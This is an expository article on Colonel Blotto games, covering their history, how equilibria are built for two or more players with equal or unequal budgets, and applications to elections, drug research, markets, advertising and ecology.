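# Colonel Blotto games as models of elections, drug research, local markets, advertising and ecology

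## The Colonel Blotto game and its terms

In a Colonel Blotto game, rivals simultaneously divide fixed budgets among several prizes, and whoever commits the most to a prize wins all of it. Game theorists call each prize a battlefield, even when the game doesn't model a war. The French mathematician Émile Borel described the first such game in 1921, and researchers have since applied it well beyond war. In *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020), Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti extended the game from two players to many and named five settings it may describe.

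Political parties divide campaign money, or their candidates' time, among districts that each elect a single winner. Drug companies divide research budgets among potential drugs, and the first to develop a drug may take the patent and all the profit. Companies in the same industry enter several new local markets, and whichever puts the most into a market may come to dominate it. Sellers of substitute products advertise to consumers who will probably each buy only one. Species in a habitat compete to fill ecological niches, with strategies that evolve by natural selection rather than being chosen.

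Boix-Adserà and colleagues use these examples to motivate their mathematics, and they hedge most of them. Drug research is a Blotto game if the first developer gets everything. Competition between species is one if only a single species can fill each niche, and even then they write only that "we can potentially think of" species in this way. Whether the conditions hold in each field is an empirical question.

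### The rules

In its general form the game has k players and n battlefields. Each battlefield has a value, which is the same for every player, and each player has a budget. All the players decide at the same moment, without seeing one another's choices, how much of their budget to put on each battlefield. The amounts cannot be negative and cannot add up to more than the budget. Whoever puts the most on a battlefield collects its whole value, and players who tie for the most split that value evenly. A player's payoff is the sum of what they collect:

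payoff to player i = the sum, over the battlefields where i has the highest bid, of v / m

where v is the battlefield's value and m is the number of players tied at the top (m = 1 if nobody ties). Every battlefield's value goes to somebody, so the payoffs always add up to the same total. That makes this a constant-sum game: whatever one player gains, the others lose.

Solving a game means finding an equilibrium, a set of strategies (one for each player) from which no player gains by changing only their own. This is harder than it looks in the Blotto game, as a small example shows. Suppose Alice and Bob have 12 units each and compete for three battlefields worth 1 apiece. If Bob knows that Alice will play 4, 4, 4, he can play 0, 6, 6 and win two battlefields to her one. But if Alice knows that Bob will play 0, 6, 6, she can play 5, 7, 0 and win the first two. Bob can beat that with 8, 0, 4,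 and so on without end.

No fixed allocation stops the chain, because no pair of fixed allocations is an equilibrium. In an equilibrium of fixed allocations, Alice and Bob would each get at least 1.5 points, since either could copy the other and tie on every battlefield. Only 3 points are available, so each would get exactly 1.5. But Bob can always get 2 by leaving empty a battlefield where Alice has placed units and using the units he saves to beat her on the other two.

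That leaves mixed strategies, which choose among allocations at random with set probabilities. Bob's raid worked because he knew which battlefield to give up and how much he needed to win the others, and he cannot know this if Alice randomises well. In this small case, she can make the amount on each battlefield equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Any allocation that spends all 12 units and puts no more than 8 on one battlefield, such as 0, 6, 6 or 4, 4, 4, then earns Bob 1.5 on average. The difficulty is that her three random amounts must always add up to 12, and much of the game's mathematics concerns that constraint.

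There are exceptions. With two equal battlefields and equal budgets, outspending a rival on one means falling short on the other, so any way of spending the whole budget is as good as any other. Kovenock and Roberson (2010) point out in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* that if one of two players has more than n times the other's budget, that player can outbid the other's entire budget on all n battlefields at once. If one of three battlefields is worth more than the other two together, players with equal budgets should put everything on it.

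### From Borel to Roberson

According to Young (1978), in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, Borel's version had three points to defend against an aggressor with equal forces. His 1921 note was short (four pages in Econometrica's English translation), but Boix-Adserà and colleagues call it the first paper in game theory to describe pure strategies, meaning fixed choices, and mixed ones. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit the note with the equilibrium for three equal battlefields and equal budgets, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues date that solution to a 1938 book by Borel and Jean Ville. The later date looks safer, since Kovenock and Roberson also cite the 1938 book for a three-battlefield analysis.

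Paarporn and Marden trace the name "Colonel Blotto" to a 1950 memorandum, but Grometstein and Shoham (1989) found earlier uses, which they describe in *Colonel Richard's Game*, a paper on a missile-defence variant. The statistician John Tukey used the name in a journal in 1949 as if readers already knew it. In a 1933 puzzle book, Hubert Phillips, who wrote as "Caliban", had Colonel Blotto lead four units against four mountain fortresses, without knowing how three enemy units were divided among them. Phillips's scoring was slightly different because Blotto got credit for enemy units overcome as well as for fortresses taken.

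The memorandum was *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, which Gross and Wagner (1950) wrote at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force. Their battlefields were hills, and they solved the game in three cases: two hills with any values and any budgets, three hills with any values and equal budgets, and any larger number of equal hills with equal budgets. For three hills, Blotto can choose his forces geometrically. He draws a triangle with sides proportional to the hills' values, draws the largest circle that fits inside, and raises a dome over the circle. He picks a point at random on the surface of the dome and drops it straight down onto the triangle. Lines from that point to the corners cut the triangle into three smaller ones, and Blotto divides his forces in proportion to their areas. The three areas add up to the whole triangle, so he uses exactly his budget, and the shape of the dome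 makes the amount on each hill uniformly distributed, as the solution requires. This is one of many solutions. Gross and Wagner also built some out of hexagons, which they could break into ever finer "snowflakes" covering as small an area as one likes.

The game with unequal budgets was harder to solve. With more than two battlefields, it remained unsolved until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved it for any number of equal battlefields. Paarporn and Marden date the current wave of research on the game to that result. In 2020, Boix-Adserà and colleagues still described the solution for games with both unequal budgets and unequal battlefields as incomplete.

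In 1993 the economist Roger Myerson, who wanted to compare voting systems for elections with several candidates, simplified the game for more than two players by requiring budgets to hold only on average. This version, now known as the General Lotto game, is a good approximation of the original only when there are many battlefields. The strict version with several players, in which budgets must hold exactly, remained unsolved for nearly thirty more years, until Boix-Adserà and colleagues solved some cases, all with equal budgets.

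### Four questions about any application

How well Borel's game describes a real contest depends on four assumptions, any of which may fail. The prize on each battlefield is undivided. The biggest spender there wins it for certain, not just probably. Budgets are fixed, and unspent money is worth nothing. Players want the greatest total value, rather than a majority of the battlefields or one complete set of them. This list draws on distinctions in Kovenock and Roberson's survey.

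Whether a prize is undivided sometimes depends on what the analyst counts as a battlefield. A parliamentary seat goes to one candidate however the votes are counted. In advertising, the prize is undivided if each battlefield is a single consumer, who will probably buy only one of two toothpaste brands, but not if each battlefield is a city, where consumers will buy some of each.

A separate rule determines who wins each battlefield. Under the highest-bid rule, which economists also call the auction rule, the player who commits the most resources to a battlefield wins it with certainty. Under the lottery rule, a player's chance of winning equals that player's share of all the resources committed there, as if each dollar bought a ticket in a draw. Suppose one company spends $60 million on a drug and its only rival spends $40 million. Under the highest-bid rule, the first company gets the patent.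 Under the lottery rule, it has a 60% chance and its rival has a 40% chance. Either way, one company gets the whole patent, so Kovenock and Roberson count both as winner-take-all contests.

The gap between the rules widens with more rivals. If one company spends $30 million and seven others spend $10 million each, the biggest spender still loses seven times in ten under the lottery rule. So a patent having a single owner is no evidence for the highest-bid rule. Testing that rule requires knowing what the losers spent.

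The lottery formula can also describe a prize that players split. If two sellers spend 60 and 40 on advertising in a city, the first may get 60% of the customers rather than a 60% chance of getting all of them. The two cases are equivalent for a seller who cares only about average profit, so theorists can analyze them the same way, but a good fit to the formula does not show whether the prize was divided.

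The best way to play depends heavily on which rule holds. Under the highest-bid rule, spending slightly more than a rival turns a loss into a win, which is why Bob's raid worked. Under the lottery rule, the same raid is a mistake. Against Alice's 4, 4, 4, Bob's 0, 6, 6 gives him no chance on the first battlefield and a 60% chance on each of the others, or 1.2 battlefields on average. He would have won 1.5 on average by copying her. Players also no longer need to randomise, because fixed allocations in proportion to the battlefields' values form an equilibrium. We would therefore expect spending under the lottery rule to be steady and predictable, rather than erratic and unpredictable as under the highest-bid rule.

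A fixed budget links the battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson show that if a player wants to maximize total value, and the cost of fighting on one battlefield does not depend on spending elsewhere, the contest splits into n separate contests that the player can consider one at a time. A company that can borrow for any project worth funding is close to this case, but an election campaign with a set amount of money is not, since it has little use for money left over after the election.

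Some players fall in between, with a limit on their spending but the freedom to keep what they do not spend. Roberson and Kvasov (2012), in *The non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto game*, analysed this case under the highest-bid rule and found that the standard solution carries over more than one might expect, so long as the budgets are not too unequal. Whether players spend everything depends on the size of their budgets relative to the prizes. By the formulas in Kovenock and Roberson's survey, two companies competing for three drugs worth $20 million each would both spend everything if they had $20 million each, even though they could keep it. With $100 million each, they would spend about $30 million on average and keep the rest. The fact that unspent money has some value is therefore probably not enough reason to reject the model, and a better test is whether the budget limit actually restricts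 what players spend.

Players may aim to win as many battlefields as possible or to maximise their chance of winning a majority. Young notes that these aims are essentially the same with three equal battlefields and equal budgets, because apart from ties each player wins either one or two. With five battlefields, the aims can conflict. A plan that wins all five half the time and only two the other half averages 3.5 wins, against 3 for a plan that always wins exactly three. A party should therefore prefer the first plan if it wants as many seats as possible on average, but the second if it wants to govern.

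Needing a complete set is much more demanding. Kovenock and Roberson give the example of a new product that depends on a collection of related patents. In a more extreme example from Young, two lobbyists with equal budgets bid for the votes of three legislators, and the bill passes only if all three support it. However the lobbyist in favour divides the money, the opponent can outbid it for at least one legislator, and by randomising the opponent can block the bill with probability 1. With the same budget, the lobbyist in favour could expect half the votes on average, or an even chance of winning a majority. Young also found that the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, if the bill needs the first legislator's vote and at least one of the other two. Both lobbyists then want to spend nearly everything on the first legislator, but there is no best amount to hold back.

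## How two or more rivals divide their budgets

To find an equilibrium under the highest-bid rule, theorists usually start with the General Lotto game. Budgets in that game need only hold on average, so a player can treat each battlefield separately. Theorists then look for a way to make the same bids fit an exact budget.

### Two players with unequal budgets

Suppose Alice has 100 units, Bob has 60, and they compete for ten equal battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, show that the General Lotto version of this game has only one set of equilibrium bids. Alice's bid on each battlefield is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, which averages 10 and uses up her 100 units. Bob has a 40% chance of bidding nothing on any given battlefield. Otherwise he bids as Alice does, so he averages 6 per battlefield.

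Bob competes for 60% of the battlefields and wins half of those, which gives him 30% of the total value. On average he wins three battlefields and Alice wins seven.

Neither Alice nor Bob can do better. Each unit Bob puts on a battlefield adds 5 percentage points to his chance of winning it, up to 20 units, which guarantee a win. His 60 units therefore win him three battlefields on average, however he spreads them, unless he bids more than 20 on any one, in which case he wins fewer. Alice wins any battlefield 40% of the time with the smallest possible bid, because Bob bids nothing there that often. Each further unit adds 3 percentage points to her chance. Over ten battlefields, she wins an average of four because Bob bids nothing on them and three more from her 100 units, again however she spreads them.

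Although Bob is already behind, he wins more battlefields by giving some up without a fight. If he competed everywhere, with bids spread evenly between 0 and 12, each of Alice's units would add more than 8 percentage points to her chance of winning a battlefield. Her 100 units would then win 8.3 battlefields on average, leaving Bob 1.7. If he instead stays away from some battlefields at random, he has enough units to bid as high as Alice on the others, and he wins three on average.

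In general, a player with budget X facing a larger budget Y wins a fraction X/(2Y) of the total value. Paarporn and Marden note that this result doesn't depend on the number of battlefields or their individual values. Extra money helps the weaker player more. If Alice has 100 units and Bob raises his budget from 25 units to 50, his share of the value doubles from 12.5% to 25%. If Bob has 60 units and Alice doubles her budget from 100 to 200, her share rises only from 70% to 85%.

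### Fitting the bids to an exact budget

If Bob draws his ten bids separately, they will sometimes add up to more than 60 units. In the Colonel Blotto game, he must coordinate them so that each bid keeps the same probabilities but the total never exceeds 60. Since the total averages 60, it must then be exactly 60 every time. If both players can do this, their strategies are also an equilibrium of the Colonel Blotto game, because payoffs depend only on the probabilities of the bids on each battlefield taken separately.

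Roberson's 2006 solution for equal battlefields gives the same payoffs as the General Lotto game if the weaker player has at least 2/n of the stronger player's budget, where n is the number of battlefields. With budgets of 100 and 60, this requires at least four battlefields. With three, the General Lotto bids would range from 0 to about 67, but Bob has only 60, so he cannot make the highest bids and wins slightly less than 30% of the battlefields on average.

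As the weaker player's budget shrinks, that player concentrates on fewer and fewer battlefields, chosen at random. According to Kovenock and Roberson, payoffs in the Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games differ because the number of battlefields eventually can't fall any further. Once it reaches that limit, the General Lotto game overstates what the weaker player wins in Colonel Blotto. Paarporn and Marden consider General Lotto an accurate approximation for about ten battlefields or more. With ten, the payoffs match exactly unless one player has less than a fifth of the other's budget.

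When battlefields differ in value, the range of bids on each is proportional to its value, so bids on a very valuable battlefield can exceed the weaker player's whole budget. Bichler and Ghosh (2026) report in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* that Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic found that the General Lotto bids fit the budgets if and only if no battlefield's share of the total value exceeds half the ratio of the smaller budget to the larger. For budgets of 60 and 100, the maximum share is 30%.

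Within that limit, Bichler and Ghosh found a fast way to draw allocations from an exact equilibrium. Suppose Bob divides his 60 units among four equal battlefields, so bids run from 0 to 50. He first decides at random which two battlefields to enter for certain, which one to enter with probability 40%, and which one to leave empty. On average he enters 2.4 of the four, or 60%, as the General Lotto solution requires. To set the amounts, he picks one of several line segments in the space of possible allocations and takes a random point on it. Every point on these segments uses exactly 60 units, and he picks the segments with probabilities that give each bid the right distribution.

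An equilibrium still exists beyond the limit, but with different bids. Bichler and Ghosh also solved the open problem of approximating it. Their method comes as close to an equilibrium as desired for any two budgets and any battlefield values the players share. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the game and the precision required.

Bichler and Ghosh show that rounding all bids to a fine grid and solving the rounded game can fail badly. They give an example with two battlefields. No matter how fine the grid is, the rounded game has an equilibrium from which a player could gain a twelfth of the total value by bidding between the grid points. This happens because rounding makes ties common, and a player who can bid slightly more wins those battlefields instead of tying.

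### Many players with equal budgets

Suppose k players each have a budget of 1, and one battlefield is worth v out of a total value of V. To win it, Alice has to beat her rivals' highest bid. Boix-Adserà and colleagues extend an argument Myerson made about elections. They start from how her chance of winning should depend on her bid.

If some bids gave a player a better chance of winning per unit of budget than others, she would use those bids more and the others less, and so would her rivals. In equilibrium, her chance of winning must therefore be proportional to her bid, up to some top bid T that is certain to win, so a bid of x wins with probability x/T.

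She has k − 1 rivals. If each of them bids less than x with probability F(x), and they choose independently, she beats them all with probability F(x) multiplied by itself k − 1 times. Setting this equal to x/T gives

F(x) = (x/T)^(1/(k−1)).

The average of a bid with this distribution is T/k. A unit must also earn the same on every battlefield, or players would move their money, so T has to be proportional to the battlefield's value. Since a player's average bids must add up to 1, T = kv/V. Boix-Adserà and colleagues write the result as

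bid = (kv/V) × Beta(1/(k−1), 1).

Here Beta(a, 1) stands for a random number between 0 and 1 that falls below x with probability x^a. Drawing a number evenly between 0 and 1 and raising it to the power k − 1 produces the one needed. With two players this leaves the number unchanged, which gives the even spread of bids in Alice and Bob's game. With three players it squares the number.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose Alice bids x on a battlefield worth v. She wins with probability xV/(kv), so she earns xV/k on average, whatever the value of v. Each unit of budget therefore earns V/k on any battlefield, as long as she doesn't exceed its top bid. Her budget of 1 can't earn more than V/k, which is an equal share of the total and what she gets by bidding like everyone else.

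More rivals make the bids more extreme. The formula gives these figures, with bids as multiples of the average bid on the same battlefield:

| Players | Highest bid | Median bid | Chance of a bid below a tenth of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 18% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 38% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 60% |

If ten players spread their bids evenly over a range, the highest of nine rival bids would nearly always be close to the top, and a middling bid would be mostly wasted. Players do better with token bids on most battlefields and very large bids on a few. In a game with many rivals, a company that puts almost nothing into most of its markets is following equilibrium play, though this might look like a lack of interest.

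### Exact budgets for many players

Boix-Adserà and colleagues found two ways to make these bids add up to the budget. The first works for any number of players if the battlefields can form k groups of equal total value. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of splitting a whole into random parts. Alice draws k independent random numbers from a gamma distribution with shape parameter 1/(k−1) and divides each by their total. The results add up to 1, and each has the required Beta distribution. She spends one part on each group, dividing it among the group's battlefields in proportion to their value.

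With three players and six equal battlefields, for example, Alice would sort the battlefields into three pairs and always bid the same on both battlefields in a pair. Her rivals cannot exploit this pattern, even if they know the pairs, because their expected winnings on each battlefield depend only on the probabilities of her bids there, and those are correct.

The required grouping is not always possible. It works for equal battlefields if their number is a multiple of the number of players, but not for four players and six equal battlefields, a case that Boix-Adserà and colleagues left open. This problem does not arise when players compete over a continuous area. *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (Jayanti, 2021) extends the method to a line and to the surface of a sphere, which players can cut into as many equal regions as they need. One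 of Jayanti's examples is mobile data providers competing to offer the best signal in each place.

The second method works only for three players, but it handles a much wider range of battlefield values. It relies on the fact that if you pick a point at random on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, each of its three coordinates is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. (Gross and Wagner's dome worked for the same reason.) The squares of the coordinates always add up to 1, because the point is at distance 1 from the centre. Each square also has the distribution that the formula requires for three players, so the three squares can serve as a set of bids for three equal battlefields.

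For more battlefields, or unequal ones, Alice still picks one random point on the sphere but measures it along n directions instead of three. A sphere looks the same from every side, so the measurement along any direction is evenly spread and its square has the right distribution. The highest bid on each battlefield equals the squared length of its direction, which has to be 3v/V. Boix-Adserà and colleagues give a procedure for finding directions with these lengths for which the squares always add up to 1. The procedure works whenever no battlefield is worth more than a third of the total. With a more valuable battlefield, the highest bid would exceed the whole budget.

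A game outside this limit may still have an equilibrium, but with different bids. For example, if there is only one battlefield, every player puts their whole budget on it.

### Three players on three battlefields

In the smallest case, Alice, Bob and Carol each have a budget of 1 and compete for three equal battlefields. Alice picks a random point on the sphere and bids its squared coordinates, for example 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10. She bids a third on each battlefield on average, but the formula implies that she puts more than half of her budget on one battlefield 88% of the time, and more than two thirds 55% of the time.

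If Carol leaves, Alice and Bob go back to spreading their bids evenly between 0 and two thirds of the budget. Each still puts more than half of the budget on one battlefield 75% of the time.

With three players, Alice also does no worse by putting her whole budget on one battlefield than by splitting it evenly. Against two rivals who play the equilibrium, bidding a fraction x of her budget wins a battlefield with probability x, so she can expect to win one battlefield either way. Against a single rival, the probability is 1.5x, up to a bid of two thirds. An even split then wins her 1.5 battlefields on average, but putting everything on one wins only 1, because the last third of her budget doesn't improve her chance of winning it.

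How widely players spread their budgets also depends on the number of battlefields. With three players and thirty equal battlefields, no bid exceeds a tenth of the budget, so each player spreads the money fairly widely, though bids still vary from almost nothing to three times the average.

### Choosing only which battlefields to enter

In one version of the game, players decide only whether to compete on each battlefield. Boix-Adserà and colleagues call this version Boolean Blotto, since each bid is either 0 or 1. Each player may enter a fixed number of battlefields. The entrants share a battlefield's value equally, and if nobody enters, all the players share it. The researchers suggest this game might describe candidates who each choose a few issues to campaign on.

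With two players, each should enter the most valuable battlefields they can, whatever the rival does, because entering a battlefield always gains a player half its value. If the rival is there, the player gets half the value instead of nothing, and if the rival isn't, the player gets all of it instead of half.

When there are more players, each must also consider how many others will enter the same battlefield. Suppose there are two battlefields, worth 1 and 0.25, and each player can enter only one. If all k players enter the larger, each gets 1/k from it and 0.25/k from the smaller one, which nobody entered, for a total of 1.25/k. A player who switches to the smaller battlefield gets its full 0.25 but nothing from the larger. Switching is therefore better only if 0.25 is more than 1.25/k, which requires more than five players. With five or fewer, nobody enters the smaller battlefield.

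Above that number, players randomise until both battlefields are equally attractive. In general, if each of the other players enters a battlefield with probability p, entering it gains a player

(v/k) × (1 − (1−p)^(k−1)) / p.

This gain falls as p rises. In the example, it implies that each of six players enters the smaller battlefield about 7% of the time, and each of ten players about 17%. As the number of players grows, the figure approaches 20%, the smaller battlefield's share of the total value.

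A player who can enter several battlefields again has to match the probabilities while entering an exact number of battlefields, but here that is easy. Suppose Alice may enter two battlefields. She divides a line of length 2 into one stretch per battlefield, each as long as the probability of entering that battlefield. She then marks a random point on the first half of the line and a second point exactly 1 further along, and enters the battlefields whose stretches contain those points. No stretch is longer than 1, so she never picks the same battlefield twice. This works for any number of players with equal budgets and for any battlefield values, so the Boolean game is more completely solved than the original. The probabilities have no known simple formula, but a computer can approximate them quickly.

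### Unequal budgets with three or more players

In *Multiplayer General Lotto Blotto game*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024) made the first progress on unequal budgets, though only for games where players need to stay within budget only on average. They proved that an equilibrium exists for any number of players, any budgets and any battlefield values, even if those values differ between players.

The usual existence theorems don't apply, partly because a player may have no best reply. If a rival always bids 1, a player wants to bid as little above 1 as possible, but there is no smallest number above 1. Liu and colleagues therefore restricted players to a grid of possible bids with an upper limit and proved that this game has an equilibrium. They then showed that, with three or more players, the equilibrium bids approach an equilibrium of the original game as the grid becomes finer.

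On a single battlefield, all players have the same highest bid. The richest player never bids zero. A player poorer than the top two either bids zero or bids above a minimum, which is higher for players with less money. Poor players therefore bid rarely but high, and only richer players make small bids.

When three players with average budgets of 100, 100 and 50 compete for one battlefield, the paper's equations imply that the poorest player bids nothing 74% of the time and otherwise bids between about 136 and 250. The other two bid anywhere from 0 to 250. The poorest player wins 20% of the time, which equals that player's share of the money. With only two players, the weaker one wins less than their share. Bob, for example, had 37.5% of the money and won 30%. On a single battlefield, players' chances of winning are proportional to their budgets whenever at least two players tie for the largest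 budget. Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique under the same condition.

With several battlefields there may be more than one equilibrium. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three players with budgets of 10, 6 and 6 compete for two equal battlefields. The richest spends an average of 5 on each. The other two may each spend 3 on each battlefield, or they may specialise, with one spending 4 on the first and 2 on the second and the other doing the reverse. The highest bids reported imply that the richest player wins about 52% of the total value when the others split their budgets evenly and just under 50% when they specialise. The two poorer players therefore do slightly better by specialising, but they cannot arrange this if everyone moves at once without talking.

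Players specialise much more when there are many of them and no two have the same relative values for any pair of battlefields. Liu and colleagues prove that at most three players can then compete for both battlefields in any given pair. With a hundred players and ten battlefields, the average player competes for fewer than three battlefields.

None of this gives strategies that meet an exact budget every time. For three or more players with unequal exact budgets, there is still no general solution, and even the existence of an equilibrium may need a better proof. Boix-Adserà and colleagues state that an equilibrium always exists, citing a theorem by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. Bichler and Ghosh point out that the theorem's conditions can fail even with two players. They proved what they needed for the two-player game directly, but their argument does not cover games with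 more players.

### When players value battlefields differently

Even a two-player game can have several equilibria when the players value the battlefields differently. Kovenock and Roberson give an example of a General Lotto game with equal budgets and five equilibria. One group of battlefields makes up 81% of the total value to Alice but only 9% to Bob, and a second group makes up 9% to her and 81% to him. They agree about the remaining 10%. In the even equilibrium, each player gets 82% of what the battlefields are worth to them. In the most lopsided, one player gets 93% and the other 54%.

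Their formulas imply that, in the equilibrium that favours Alice, she spends about two thirds of her budget attacking Bob's favourite battlefields, although they are worth little to her. Bob has to spend 97% of his budget defending them, so he has almost nothing left to attack her favourites, and she wins those while spending little. Each strategy is a best response to the other. Multiple equilibria remain when the battlefields' values change slightly, so predicting the outcome of such a contest requires some further reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another.

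With many players, even finding one equilibrium can be impractical. In *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (September 2026), Bichler and Ghosh studied games in which resources come in whole units. A computer can find an equilibrium in a reasonable time when two players value the battlefields alike, but the problem is PPAD-hard when many players value them differently, even if each player has only three units.

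PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method to find it. In a standard illustration, you stand at one end of a path in a vast network of separate paths. The path must have another end, but reaching it may take more steps than any computer could perform. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Researchers generally believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

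Bichler and Ghosh prove their result by building a logic circuit out of a Blotto game. A player with three units puts one on each of its two favourite battlefields, and its choice of where to put the third represents 0 or 1. Other players, with one or two units each, move to different battlefields in response. Bichler and Ghosh set the values of the battlefields so that these moves act like NOT and AND gates. The circuit can contain loops, so one cannot just work through it from start to finish. Any good enough approximation to an equilibrium gives a consistent set of values for the whole circuit, and finding such a set is known to be PPAD-hard.

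"Good enough" here means that every allocation a player ever uses must be nearly as good as the best one available. Under the weaker requirement that players do nearly as well as possible on average, Bichler and Ghosh prove hardness only for an error that shrinks as the number of players grows. The result is also about the worst case, and a contest between three parties or four companies may be easy to solve. Still, it weakens the assumption that many rivals with different priorities would reach an equilibrium, since no known method would reliably get them there. Experiments can test how close real players come.

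The difficulty of finding an equilibrium depends heavily on how many units each player has. If each has only one, the game reduces to choosing a single battlefield, and a computer can quickly find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Bichler and Ghosh leave the case of two units open. The one-unit result depends on splitting ties equally. If the rules may favour some players in a tie, as when an incumbent or a better-known brand has an advantage, the problem is PPAD-hard with one unit each, even if all the players value the battlefields alike.

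## Advertising to consumers and regions

Companies that sell substitutes, such as rival brands of toothpaste, can treat advertising as a contest for individual consumers or for regions. Boix-Adserà and colleagues take the first view, since each consumer will probably buy only one brand. For this example they cite *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* (1958), in which Lawrence Friedman, who worked at M&M's Candies in New Jersey, offered several models for dividing a budget among areas and media. *Competition Among Asymmetric Sellers With Fixed Supply* (Feige, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2013) describes the one that later researchers took up, some of them to study political campaigns. In that model, each region is a battlefield, and firms split its sales in proportion to what they spend there.

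Under the highest-bid rule, the seller who advertises most to a consumer always makes the sale. Two sellers with equal budgets would then spend a random amount on each consumer, between nothing and twice the average, even if all the consumers were alike. To do this they would need to aim advertisements at individuals, but a television campaign reaches a whole region at once. The rule does not describe regional sales well, because several brands of toothpaste sell in the same town, whereas under the rule the brand that advertised most there would make every sale.

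Under the lottery rule, the heaviest advertiser is the most likely to win each consumer but is not certain to. If a brand has a 60% chance of winning each of 100,000 consumers in a region, and they choose independently, it will make very close to 60% of the sales. Friedman's regional model is therefore compatible with consumers who each buy one product, as long as the lottery rule describes how they choose.

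### Dividing a budget among regions

Under the lottery rule, a firm that spends x in a region worth v, where its rivals together spend y, wins vx/(x + y). Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, give the rate at which further spending there adds to its winnings:

v × y / (x + y)²

This rate falls as x rises, so each dollar earns less than the one before. A firm does best when its last dollar earns the same in every region where it spends. Liu and colleagues compare this way of spending to pouring water. Money goes first to the region with the highest return, until its return falls to that of the next-highest region, and then to both.

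Now suppose that every firm divides its budget in proportion to the regions' values. Let B be one firm's budget, T the total of all the budgets and V the total value of the regions. In a region worth v, the firm spends Bv/V and all the firms together spend Tv/V. The last dollar the firm spends there earns

v × ((T − B)v/V) / (Tv/V)² = V(T − B)/T².

The region's value cancels out, so a firm's last dollar earns the same in every region and no firm can gain by moving money. Each firm accounts for a fraction B/T of the spending in every region and wins the same fraction of the total value. No firm needs to randomise, because its best reply is always a single allocation. Liu and colleagues credit Friedman with proving that two firms have only one such equilibrium, and Duffy and Matros with extending the analysis to more firms in 2015.

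Take three firms with budgets of 6, 3 and 3, and regions worth 5, 3 and 2:

| Value of region | Large firm spends | Each small firm spends | Large firm wins | Each small firm wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Total: 10 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.50 |

If the small firm left the largest region and spent 1.8 and 1.2 in the other two, it would win 40% of each, for a total of 2, which is less than the 2.5 it has now. Under the highest-bid rule, the small firm would win nothing with the allocation in the table, but the same move would tie it with the large firm in two regions, for a total of 2.5.

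Firms that follow this equilibrium have no reason to keep their plans secret, since their rivals are already making the best reply. Liu and colleagues studied what happens when one of two firms commits its budget first, for example when small retailers can see what a large company has done. The leader gains nothing by moving first if both firms value the regions in the same way. If they value the regions differently, perhaps because their profit margins differ, the leader can gain, and in some cases both firms do.

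### Where one firm's advertising works better

Friedman's rule takes account only of what each region is worth. In a short Japanese note, Uchiyama (内山, 1966), in *販売力を考慮したときの広告費の最適配分* ("Optimal Allocation of Advertising Costs, Allowing for Selling Power"), added each firm's selling power, meaning how likely shoppers are to see its product. Uchiyama proposed measuring this as the brand's share of shelf space multiplied by the share of shops that stock it. Let firm A have selling power p in a region and firm B have q, scaled so that p + q = 1. If they spend a and b there, A's share of the region's sales is

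pa / (pa + qb).

In equilibrium the two firms still divide their budgets in the same proportions as each other. If A's budget is X, B's is Y and a region is worth S, both spend there in proportion to

pqS / (pX + qY)².

If selling power is equal everywhere, this reduces to Friedman's rule. Otherwise it amounts to multiplying the region's value by A's share of sales there and by B's share. That product is largest when the two shares are equal, so both firms spend extra money in closely contested regions.

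Suppose firms A and B each have 6 units to spend on the same three regions, and A's selling power is 0.8 in the region worth 5 and 0.5 in the other two. Under Friedman's rule, each firm would spend 3 units in the largest region. Under Uchiyama's formula, each spends about 2.3 units there and the rest in the other two regions, where the firms are evenly matched. A still takes 80% of the sales in the largest region.

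When budgets are unequal, contests are closest where the advertiser with less money has proportionally more selling power. If A has twice B's budget, advertisers spend the most relative to a region's value where B's selling power is twice A's. Uchiyama remarked that advertisers already favoured close regions from experience, but gave no figures. According to *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019), Robson extended Friedman's results in a similar way in 2005.

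### From the lottery rule towards the highest-bid rule

Theorists can make a contest more or less sensitive to spending by raising each firm's spending to a power r before comparing the amounts. A firm that spends x against a rival's y then wins a share of

x^r / (x^r + y^r).

With r = 1 this is the lottery rule, so a firm that spends 60 against 40 wins 60%. The same firm wins 69% with r = 2, 88% with r = 5 and more than 99.9% with r = 20. The formula approaches the highest-bid rule as r grows. When r is close to zero, both firms get about half, whatever they spend.

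When r is the same in every region and no greater than 1, dividing the budget in proportion to value is still an equilibrium. More generally, *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* shows that two players always have a fixed-allocation equilibrium if r is at most 1 on every battlefield, even if r varies across battlefields. If r is above 1 on even one battlefield, such an equilibrium may not exist.

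When r is above 1, small amounts of spending achieve very little, so a poor firm may do better to concentrate. Suppose a firm with 9 units and a firm with 3 compete in three regions worth 1 each, and the larger firm spends 3 in every region. With r = 1, the smaller firm wins a total of 0.75 by spending 1 in each region, but only 0.5 by spending everything in one. With r = 2, spreading the money wins a tenth of each region, or 0.3 in total, while concentrating it still wins 0.5. But if the smaller firm concentrates, the larger firm then wants to move money to that region from the other two.

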